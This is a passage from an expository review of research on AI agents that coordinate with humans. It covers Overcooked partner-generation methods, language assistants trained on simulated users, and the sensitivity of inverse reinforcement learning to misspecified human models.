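Training more partners one by one is expensive, and each of them still represents only one way of playing. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced GAMMA, which learns a continuous range of partners from recorded games. They had a simulated population play 100,000 games and trained a network with two parts. An encoder compresses a game $\tau$ into 16 numbers $z$, which summarise how the player behaved. A decoder predicts each of the player's actions from $z$ and the game so far. Training maximises

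$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\log p_\theta(a_t\mid z,\tau_{0:t-1})\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid\tau)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the summaries close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw of $z$ gives a usable partner. The encoder resembles ToMnet's character net, but here it is used to produce new partners. In each practice game, the agent that will later play with people is paired with a partner made from a newly drawn $z$. The agent never receives $z$ and has to adjust to what the partner does.

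A small human data set can help make the generator's partners more like people. Liang and colleagues ran a few dozen recorded human games through the encoder and averaged their summaries to get $\bar z$. They then drew partners from $\mathcal N(\bar z,I)$ instead of $\mathcal N(0,I)$, which moves the centre of the distribution towards human play but keeps its width. They also fine-tuned the decoder on the same games. The shift corrects how often each kind of partner appears, and the fine-tuning can add behaviour that the simulated population lacked.

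Eighty people played one-minute games with the resulting agents in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen with two kinds of soup. The table gives the average team score. "Direct" means the agent practised with the listed partners themselves, and "generator" means it practised with partners generated from their games.

| Source of the practice partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generator | Two soups, direct | Two soups, generator |
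|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents at several stages of training (FCP) | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| Agents trained to play differently with each other than with themselves (CoMeDi) | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Agents rewarded for varied behaviour (MEP) | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings only | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP, steered with human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

Agents that practiced with partners from the generator trained on MEP games scored 21 points more in Counter Circuit, and 11 more with two soups, than agents that practiced with partners from the generator trained on human recordings. The shortfall against human training, measured here in points rather than accuracy, was therefore negative. This is probably because a few dozen human games were too few to train a good generator from scratch. They were apparently enough to improve one that had already learned from simulation,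 as with the gambling networks.

The contribution of the steering itself is less certain. The scores rose from 81 to 91 and from 88 to 93, but Liang and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, and they list a longer training schedule for agents that used human data. In the two-soup kitchen, the steered agent was not significantly better than the one trained with an ordinary human proxy (p = .426). The p-values for other comparisons go as low as $10^{-113}$. A test on eighty people could hardly give such a low value unless it treated many observations from each person as independent, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

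Fine-tuning on so few games could also give very poor results. In an earlier round of human tests, fine-tuning only the decoder gave 104 points in the two-soup kitchen, while fine-tuning both parts gave 34. Liang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original network largely fixed the problem.

The generator also can't produce a strategy that was missing from its training games, however many partners are drawn from it. The CoMeDi population never used tomatoes, so the partners generated from its games didn't either. The agent trained with those partners scored only 35 points with people in the two-soup kitchen.

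### Searching for difficult partners

Random draws also spend much of the training on partners the agent can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second network, the adversary, that searches GAMMA's generator for partners the agent handles badly. An adversary with no other constraint would soon choose partners who refuse to cook. The method, called GOAT, prevents this by freezing the generator, which has learned only from cooperative games, and by scoring each partner $P$ by the agent's regret:

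$$\text{regret}=V(P,P)-V(P,C)$$

$V(P,P)$ is what the partner earns with a copy of itself, and $V(P,C)$ is what it earns with the agent $C$. Suppose a partner who always walks clockwise earns 100 points with a copy and 40 with the agent. The regret is the difference, 60, so the adversary will choose this partner until the agent learns to give way. A partner who stands in a corner earns nothing with a copy, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. When the researchers replaced regret with a search for the lowest score, the adversary settled on idle partners like this, and the agent learned less.

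Forty people played with GOAT and five other agents. In the two-soup kitchen, GOAT scored 38% more than the best previous method tested. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA (p = .349) or MEP (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to all three scoring close to the maximum.

The version of GAMMA in this comparison was trained only with simulated partners. The study therefore shows that a better search of a simulated population can improve play with people, but not whether it can replace the few dozen human games that Liang and colleagues used for steering. GOAT is also limited by its generator, since the adversary can only choose among partners the generator can produce.

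### New partners in new kitchens

All the agents described so far trained in the kitchen where they later met people. A household robot would face an unfamiliar kitchen and an unfamiliar person at the same time. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies both during training. Its method, CECP, first trains six agents by self-play in thousands of computer-generated kitchens and saves a copy of each at an early, a middle and a late stage. A new agent then practises with these saved partners in generated kitchens. It also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move.

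Seventy-three people each played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or the ring-shaped kitchen. CECP had trained in neither kitchen, but it scored significantly higher on average with people than each of the four competitors, out of five, that had trained in the kitchen used for the test. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. The comparison did not include GAMMA or GOAT, so it does not show which method works best with people.

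Because CECP predicts the next state, Zhang and colleagues could check whether it expected its partner to move up, down, left or right, or to stay still. Its predictions were well above chance for the best simulated partners and above chance for the human participants. This comes close to the missing test of ToMnet on people, since a network trained only with simulated agents, and without any human data, predicted human movements.

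However, beating chance is easy here. People often keep walking in the same direction or stand still, so a rule that repeats the last move might do it too. Zhang and colleagues trained no comparison network on human games, so it is unknown how far their network falls short of one that learned from people. Its predictions were more accurate for participants who scored well. An assistant of this kind may therefore be least accurate at predicting beginners, who need the most help.

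The researchers also checked whether CECP's internal state reflects how skilled its partner is. They trained a simple classifier to predict from that state whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, then applied it to the games with people. On average, participants classed as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relationship was loose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the internal state captures broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do.

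CECP also changed its behaviour with its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearer pot needed two more onions and the farther pot needed one. With a well-trained simulated partner, CECP put its onion in the nearer pot, apparently leaving the rest to the partner. With a poorly trained one, it walked to the farther pot and completed that soup itself. This may not be the right response to a human beginner. A half-trained network and a person who has just learned the controls can both be slow, but they probably make different mistakes.

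### Unfamiliar states or unfamiliar partners?

Agents might fail with new partners because they end up in unfamiliar situations, which has little to do with understanding the partner. If a new partner leaves plates and onions in unusual places, the agent may never have learned what to do in such a kitchen, whoever put them there. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so the other player needs to learn only that rule to guess correctly. Yet guessers trained by self-play failed with new partners because they had learned only the bulbs that their own partner used. A guesser trained with a partner who pressed buttons at random was always right.

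To test this explanation in Overcooked, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten with varied starting states. For the second group, they repeatedly let all the agents play with one another, saved every tenth state, and started practice games from these states. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself. The table gives the agents' average scores when paired with a copy of themselves and with the other agents in their group.

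| Kitchen | Ordinary, with a copy | Ordinary, with others | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, agents scored almost as well with new partners as with copies of themselves. In the others, training from varied starting states reduced the gap by 87% (Forced Coordination), 58% (Counter Circuit) and 40% (Coordination Ring). Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come largely from unfamiliar states and that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. Their conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination, but in Coordination Ring, where players have to agree on a direction, more than half the gap remained.

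The experiment also does not completely separate states from partners. The saved states came from games between the same agents that later met in the test, so they contained traces of how those partners play. No people took part, and human players may put the kitchen into states that no pair of agents would reach.

Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where only one player can see which soup to cook and wrong deliveries can cost points, so familiarity with more states is not enough to work well with a new partner. In one of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 154 points with a copy of themselves and −55 with other agents. Training from varied starting states raised the score with other agents only to −17. Self-play pairs had invented private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that new partners didn't understand.

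In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise simulated partners for coming near randomly chosen states, so that they find detours. Agents that practised with these partners scored 168 points in Counter Circuit when paired with independently trained agents of the same kind, while agents that practised without them scored 38. With 40 human participants, agents trained by this method scored highest in all five kitchens. But it is hard to vary partners without also varying states. A partner who takes a detour behaves differently and also leads the agent into new states, so the gain could come from either.

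The same study gives a reason not to judge methods by how well agents play with one another. In Kang and colleagues' tests between agents in Counter Circuit, FCP, the self-play population, scored 107 points and GAMMA scored 74. In Liang and colleagues' tests with people in that kitchen, GAMMA scored more than twice as high as FCP. The two teams trained their agents differently, which may explain part of the reversal.

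The scores with human players stand whichever explanation is right, but the reason for them is in doubt. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that a human proxy acts more randomly than a trained copy, so their proxy-trained agent also practised in a wider range of states. Their best reply is an experiment with a planning program that can calculate a good move from any state. The program still did badly with the test proxy when it assumed a perfect partner, and well when it had an exact model of the proxy. Differences in practice can't explain this result, but it comes from two kitchens and involved no people.

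The tomato example is more open to another explanation. An agent that sees a tomato in a pot can work out that it should add more tomatoes without considering what its partner likes. The older agents may have failed only because they had never seen a pot with tomatoes in it. GAMMA and GOAT widen the range of states as well as the range of partners, and neither study separated the effects of the two.

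CECP provides the strongest evidence that training partners matter separately from the range of kitchens. It did better with people than a competitor that had practised in the same wide range of generated kitchens, but only with copies of itself. CECP was also trained to predict the next state, however, so the partners may not account for the whole difference. In a simpler game, two players must choose the same one of two goals and meet there. The competitor coped well with new goal locations when its partner was familiar, but when the partner was new too, it earned about half as much as CECP. The new locations alone cannot explain that loss, although all the partners in this game were artificial.

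An experiment with human players could separate the explanations. Researchers could train self-play agents from states saved from human games, without giving them a human-like partner, and compare them with a steered version of GAMMA that used the same recordings. If the self-play agents did as well, the recordings would have been useful for the situations they contain rather than for how people act in them. Researchers could also repeat the test in a kitchen where only the human player sees the recipe, so that the agent would have to infer what that player knows. None of the kitchens in these human studies required this.

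## Language assistants trained on simulated users

Both cooks in those kitchens could see everything they needed, but much more is hidden in a conversation. A customer who contacts a shop about a broken coffee machine may want a refund, be willing to take a replacement if it comes by Friday, and hate looking up order numbers. The assistant learns this only from what she writes, and she may never mention some of it.

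Researchers often train assistants for such conversations by having a second language model play the user. This user simulator is given a goal, or a description of a person with certain preferences, that is hidden from the assistant. The two models exchange messages, and a judge (usually another language model) is given the hidden goal and scores how well the assistant served it. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. In a simpler version, the simulated user only picks the better of two answers, and the assistant is trained on many such choices.

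Training a language assistant on simulated users resembles meta-training on simulated agents. The assistant meets a new simulated user in every conversation, and it does well only if it works out from a few messages what that user wants. As with the cooking agents, good results are only indirect evidence that it inferred this correctly.

Simulated users differ from ToMnet's planners mainly in where their behaviour comes from. The planners did only what a programmer had written, whereas a language model has learned from a large amount of human text. It gives at least a tiny probability to almost any message a customer might type. But developers have trained most of these models further to be helpful assistants, which makes them polite, thorough and orderly. If no prompt can make such a model terse, vague and impatient as often as real users are, the mismatch is structural, even though each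 message is possible.

### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared people and simulators on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant has to change flights or handle returns while following company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout.

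The simulated customers made the assistant's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. A person might open by saying that she needs help with a return, but a simulator often supplied the name, email address, order number and date straight away. People also complained more when things went wrong, while several simulators politely tried another approach. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

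Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four describe the users' behaviour, one compares the assistant's success rates, and one compares the ratings users gave afterwards. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The behavioural measures compare averages, so a simulator could score well on them without reproducing the differences between individual customers.

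The participants were also playing a role, following a written task with no flight or refund of their own at stake, so real customers may differ from the simulators in other ways. The success rates are a rough measure, because τ-bench only checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Simulated ratings could not replace people's, since GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as more human-like than people did by about half the length of the scale.

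Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulator by adding their findings about how people behave to its prompt. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

### The range of real behaviour

A simulator can match average user behaviour and still leave out whole groups of users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in coding and writing conversations. For each task, they took 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and gave each conversation's goal to 24 simulators. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. A program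 sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

If a simulator is realistic, the share of simulated users in each group should be about the same as the share of real users. The table shows how much these shares differed, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
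| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on WildChat users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Mixing two good simulators helped slightly. Larger models were not reliably better. In the Llama family, the 8-billion-parameter version matched real users more closely than the 70-billion-parameter one. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced people's habit of rejecting a solution and asking for another, but it seldom produced their curt commands, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they mostly left out.

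*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors when it compared seven simulators with 1,000 real dialogues from 16 domains, such as travel planning and mental health. The comparison used eight measures, including message length, the emotions users expressed and what they revealed about themselves. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. The prompt-based simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102, with more praise for the chatbot and more about their supposed families and plans.

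Giving these simulators a fitting persona, such as an adult just diagnosed with diabetes, made what they revealed about themselves even less realistic. A model tends to use a detailed description when its prompt contains one, but a real patient may ask about breakfast without mentioning the diagnosis.

Part of the gap in both studies may come from the assistants. The simulated users talked to a different, usually newer, chatbot than the real users did, and people who get better answers have more reason to say thank you. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using one assistant throughout, and they too found the simulators overly cooperative.

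### Simulators that learn from users' messages

The simulator can also be trained on real conversations. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarised each user's goal, leaving out the details. UserLM-8b then learned to predict, from this summary and the conversation so far, the user's next message and when the user would end the conversation. Centaur learned in much the same way from people's choices in experiments.

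UserLM-8b was built from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Starting from an assistant model gave worse predictions of what people write. The table compares UserLM-8b with GPT-4o, which was told to behave like a user and make occasional typing errors.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
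| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Keeps to the role of user | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests another | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |
| Ends the conversation when the person did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |

Naous and colleagues tested whether the simulators kept to their role by having the assistant say that it did not know the answer to a quiz question and ask the user for it. GPT-4o usually tried to answer, even though it was playing the user who had asked the question.

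A GPT-4o assistant scored 57.4% on mathematics and programming problems when UserLM-8b simulated the user, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted the tasks, so nobody knows which is closer to the truth. UserLM-8b passed on less of the necessary information than the GPT-4o simulator (77% compared with 85%) and often invented extra requirements, such as a name for the function. Real users do these things too, but if UserLM-8b does them more often than real users, the 57.4% score is too low.

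The customer-service study supports this caution. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's trouble following complicated instructions, which the other three specialised simulators also had. One of them, HumanLM-opinion, was among the closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations but scored 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index.

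Training on human messages may help mainly with the kind of conversation those messages came from, which would reconcile these results. UserLM-8b also came closer to real users than the prompted simulators did on most of Liu and colleagues' measures, but many of the dialogues in that study, like all of Mehri and colleagues', were from the collection it had trained on. The gambling networks showed the same limit after fine-tuning, doing best on the kind of people who had supplied the data.

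### Testing the assistants on people

Making a simulator more realistic does not always improve the assistant it trains. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, therefore evaluated simulators by the assistants trained with them. In the main comparison, every simulator was based on the same 14-billion-parameter model, and every assistant started as the same 3-billion-parameter model. The judges, scoring rules and training method were also the same, so only the simulated user differed.

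Three of the simulators were role-playing models. The first received a goal and instructions to act like a user. The second began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and the third played varied characters, such as an impatient user. A fourth was fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, using UserLM-8b's approach.

The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, each with a checklist of what a good reply should contain. The simulators in the last two rows of the table are larger, with 32 billion parameters.

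| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play, goal only | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play, varied characters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Larger, role-play with varied characters | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Larger, fine-tuned on users' messages | 64.8% | 75.0% |

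Some of the improvement required very little human data. Replacing only the opening message with a real one raised the share of satisfied checklist items by three percentage points. Using a larger model made the fine-tuned simulator significantly more useful, but not the role-playing one. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a user, while fine-tuning lets it use its extra capacity to imitate people.

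WildBench might favour the fine-tuned simulator because its requests came from the same collection as the simulator's training data. The researchers therefore recruited 283 people, who each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better reply.

People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8). They preferred the assistant trained with goal-only role-play to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (46.5 to 54.9), so training with goal-only role-play had no measurable benefit. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57.3% of the time. The study did not include the two better role-playing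 simulators.

A test with the training simulator would have given a very different impression. When the role-playing model acted as the user, the judges' average score was 68.5 for the untrained assistant, 88.5 for the one trained with that simulator, and 88.7 for the one that people preferred. When the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, the last two assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. Testing an assistant on simulators it has not trained with may therefore catch some failures before people encounter them.

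This is strong evidence that the choice of simulator affects how well an assistant works with people, at least for a small assistant on writing tasks. It is weaker evidence that the assistant inferred people's goals. The judges knew the hidden goal during training, so the assistant gained from serving it, but nobody checked whether it had identified what participants wanted. Participants often praised replies for being comprehensive, well organised or natural, qualities most writers would appreciate. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest for creative writing and not significant for mathematics or programming.

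Suh and colleagues also did not train an assistant in live conversations with people, so we don't know how far training with simulated users falls short of training with real ones. Their successful simulator depended on a large amount of human data, but unlike a recorded conversation, it can respond to whatever a new assistant writes.

### Preferences learned from synthetic people

An assistant can please most people without learning anything about the person it is talking to. To show that it has inferred individual preferences, it has to give two users different answers to the same question, and each has to prefer their own. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained a model for this and described the task explicitly as meta-learning. Each training user *i* first makes a few choices $D_i$ between pairs of answers. The model then has to predict the user's choice $c$ between two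 answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a new question $x$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{i\sim P_{\text{synthetic}}}\Big[\mathcal L_\theta\big(x,y_1,y_2,c\mid D_i\big)\Big]$$

The prediction depends on the probability the model assigns to each answer. Training the model to predict a user's choices therefore also makes it more likely to write the kind of answer that user prefers.

All the training users were synthetic. For the main task, language models created 1,500 personas that differed in age, region and gender, and chose answers on their behalf. The researchers wanted the personas to be consistent, and varied enough that a real person would resemble some of them. If a persona's description did not settle a choice, the language model chose at random and added a detail to the description to justify it. This reduced the average uncertainty of repeated choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, equivalent to going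 from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. Few people are that consistent, so the model may rely too heavily on a real user's casual choices.

When given eight earlier choices from each user, the FSPO model's answers beat the unmodified model's 82.6% of the time for synthetic users it had not trained on. The rate rose to 90.3% when the FSPO model first wrote a description of the user, almost as high as the 90.9% the unmodified model reached when its prompt contained the true description. Fifty real people then made some choices and compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the FSPO model's answers to the unmodified model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained only to imitate answers from the data set 72.3% of the time.

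The drop from simulated users to real people was therefore at least 14 points, although a language model judged the answers given to the simulated users, while the human participants judged the answers they received. Singh and colleagues did not train a comparison model on real people's choices for this test, so it does not show how far training on simulated users falls short of training on real people.

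It is also unclear how much of the 68.2% reflects individual preferences. With synthetic users, ordinary preference training, which learns one set of preferences for everyone, beat the unmodified model 72.4% of the time. FSPO's win rate was ten points higher, and it fell to 65.7% when FSPO knew one earlier choice instead of eight. Both results suggest that FSPO adapted to individual synthetic users. But the human participants never compared FSPO with a model given ordinary preference training, so they may have preferred its answers because nearly everyone would. Showing some participants answers tailored to another participant would have tested this.

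### Tailoring to real individuals

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used real people's choices to compare individual tailoring with ordinary preference training. Two years after 1,500 people had rated chatbot answers, 530 of them returned and talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. The first had been trained on everyone's ratings together. The second had also learned a separate embedding for each person, much like ToMnet's character embedding. The third was an unmodified model, and the fourth was given a written description of the user.

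After the first reply, participants chose the individually tailored assistant 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the unmodified one 22.0% and the one with a description 17.7%. According to the researchers' statistical model, participants choosing between two assistants would prefer the tailored one to the unmodified one about 59% of the time, but to the pooled one only 53% of the time. The difference between the tailored and pooled assistants was borderline (p = .054 after correction for multiple tests).

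Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general prefer, and part of that was style. Both fine-tuned assistants flattered users more, acted more like friends and wrote longer replies. Every 100 extra characters in a first reply went with 57% higher odds of being chosen. The tailored assistant still had an advantage over the unmodified one after adjustment for length.

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment as a simulated twin of each participant. The model received each person's demographic details, statement of values and description of how an AI should behave. As a group, the twins that held their own conversations ranked the four assistants in the same order as the participants did. The table shows how often they agreed with the individual participants they imitated.

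| Method of predicting a participant's favourite of four assistants | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Twin that read the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings in the same trial | 68.8% |

The last row adjusts for people's inconsistency, since their ratings and rankings did not always agree. Even with that adjustment, the twins' choices revealed little about their originals. An assistant trained on those choices might learn what people like on average but would get poor information about who likes what. GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers used a simple prompt, so newer simulators may do better.

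The order in which the assistants were listed also affected the twins' choices much more than people's. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the assistant listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2%, while people slightly favored the one listed last. Singh and colleagues removed this bias from their synthetic choices by presenting each pair of answers in both orders and discarding pairs where the choice changed.

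Errors that develop over several turns are harder to remove. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant's next reply tended to become more flattering too, but with a simulated user it tended to become less flattering. An assistant trained only with such simulated users would get little practice with conversations in which real users and assistants reinforce each other's flattery.

A simulator that is right on average may be enough for comparing assistants. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) uses simulated users to test assistants that can see a virtual world and help users with tasks there. It reports that average scores from these tests agreed with people's preferences between two assistants 78.5% of the time in a study with 45 participants. The simulated users closely matched people in how trust and tolerance of interruptions affected their behaviour, but they spoke to the assistant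 much more often.

Human data also have limits when a product is new. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from simulated people when to offer help without being asked. It treats simulation as preparation for tests with real users, but warns that many people do not yet know how much initiative they want from such an assistant. Their first reactions may not last. Preferences about ordinary chatbots seem more settled. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% said the statements still reflected their views.

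## What a wrong model of people costs a system that acts on it

A chatbot that misjudges its user usually writes a less helpful reply, which the user can ignore. Mistakes do more harm when a system acts on its own guess, for example by ordering a product or moving someone's belongings. A value learner infers what people want from their behaviour and then acts on that inference, so the harm from a wrong model of people depends on how serious its mistakes are as well as how often it makes them.

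### When a guess is good enough to act on

Suppose an assistant in a shop can fetch a product before the customer asks for it. Its help is worth 1 if it has inferred the right product and costs 3 if it hasn't, because the customer has to return the item and start again. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant is right with probability $p$, the average value of acting is

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. In general, if correct help gains $G$ and wrong help loses $L$, the assistant should act when $p$ exceeds $L/(G+L)$.

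If the assistant relies on the observer that reported 96% when the true figure was 25%, it calculates an expected gain of about 0.85 from acting, but it loses 2 on average. With an observer that reported 25%, the assistant would be no better at guessing the product, but it would leave the customer alone and lose nothing.

An average over all customers can hide this loss. Suppose the 96% is correct for nine customers in ten but should be 25% for the tenth. The assistant then gains 0.56 per customer on average. Its designers might be satisfied, although a tenth of the customers would be better off without it.

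### How errors in the model carry over to the inferred reward

Planning a whole sequence of actions for someone is harder than choosing one product, because the system needs to know how much they value each outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning infers such a reward from behaviour, using an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. If the assumption is false, the method still produces a definite reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this need not be the person's real one. Better predictions of actions don't guarantee the right reward either, since the best predictor in Shah and colleagues' experiments inferred nearly useless rewards.

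No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward inferred from people's behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that they can, in the worst case, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering. For any data set, one can construct a person whose behaviour almost exactly matches the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong.

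One example is a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The model is correct about everyone except people with one rare preference, who are a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the number in the data. If the interval is narrow enough, even these people seldom pick a number from it, so the model predicts their choices well. But anyone who does pick such a number almost certainly has the rare preference, and the model misses this.

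Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. They also prove a milder result. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model's. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

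The right-hand side contains the KL divergence, the extra prediction loss from using the model instead of the person's true policy, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving this average halves the largest possible error in the reward. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one.

The main condition is that behaviour responds to rewards in an orderly way. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task where this condition fails, and warn that anyone who relies on the bound where it does not apply could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

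Even where it applies, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. For a person who discounts the future by a factor of $\gamma^*$ per step when the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, they show that the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the limit is 800 nats. Uniform guessing among five actions costs only 1.61 nats, so a limit of 800 rules out very little.

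Their experiments gave much better results. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. They then inferred the location of the landing pad with a series of models, ranging from a near-optimal player to the imitation network itself. The closer the model was to the imitation network, the smaller the error in the inferred location. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown number, and each model in the series was more accurate than the last. Researchers who try to improve a model of people can't be sure that their changes make it more accurate.

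### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each standard assumption tolerates, given unlimited data, under two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a system can't carry out the best policy and must choose among the rest.

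| Assumption about the person | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if every action has some probability and the best one is always the most likely | Wrong noise level only |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple rule | Wrong size of bonus only |

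Assuming that people are noisily rational is therefore much safer than assuming they are perfectly rational. The assumption still works for a clumsy person who makes unusual mistakes, but it fails for the diner who gives in at the donut store, because her most likely action there is not the best one by her own standards.

None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the resulting errors can be, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and never exceeds 1. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

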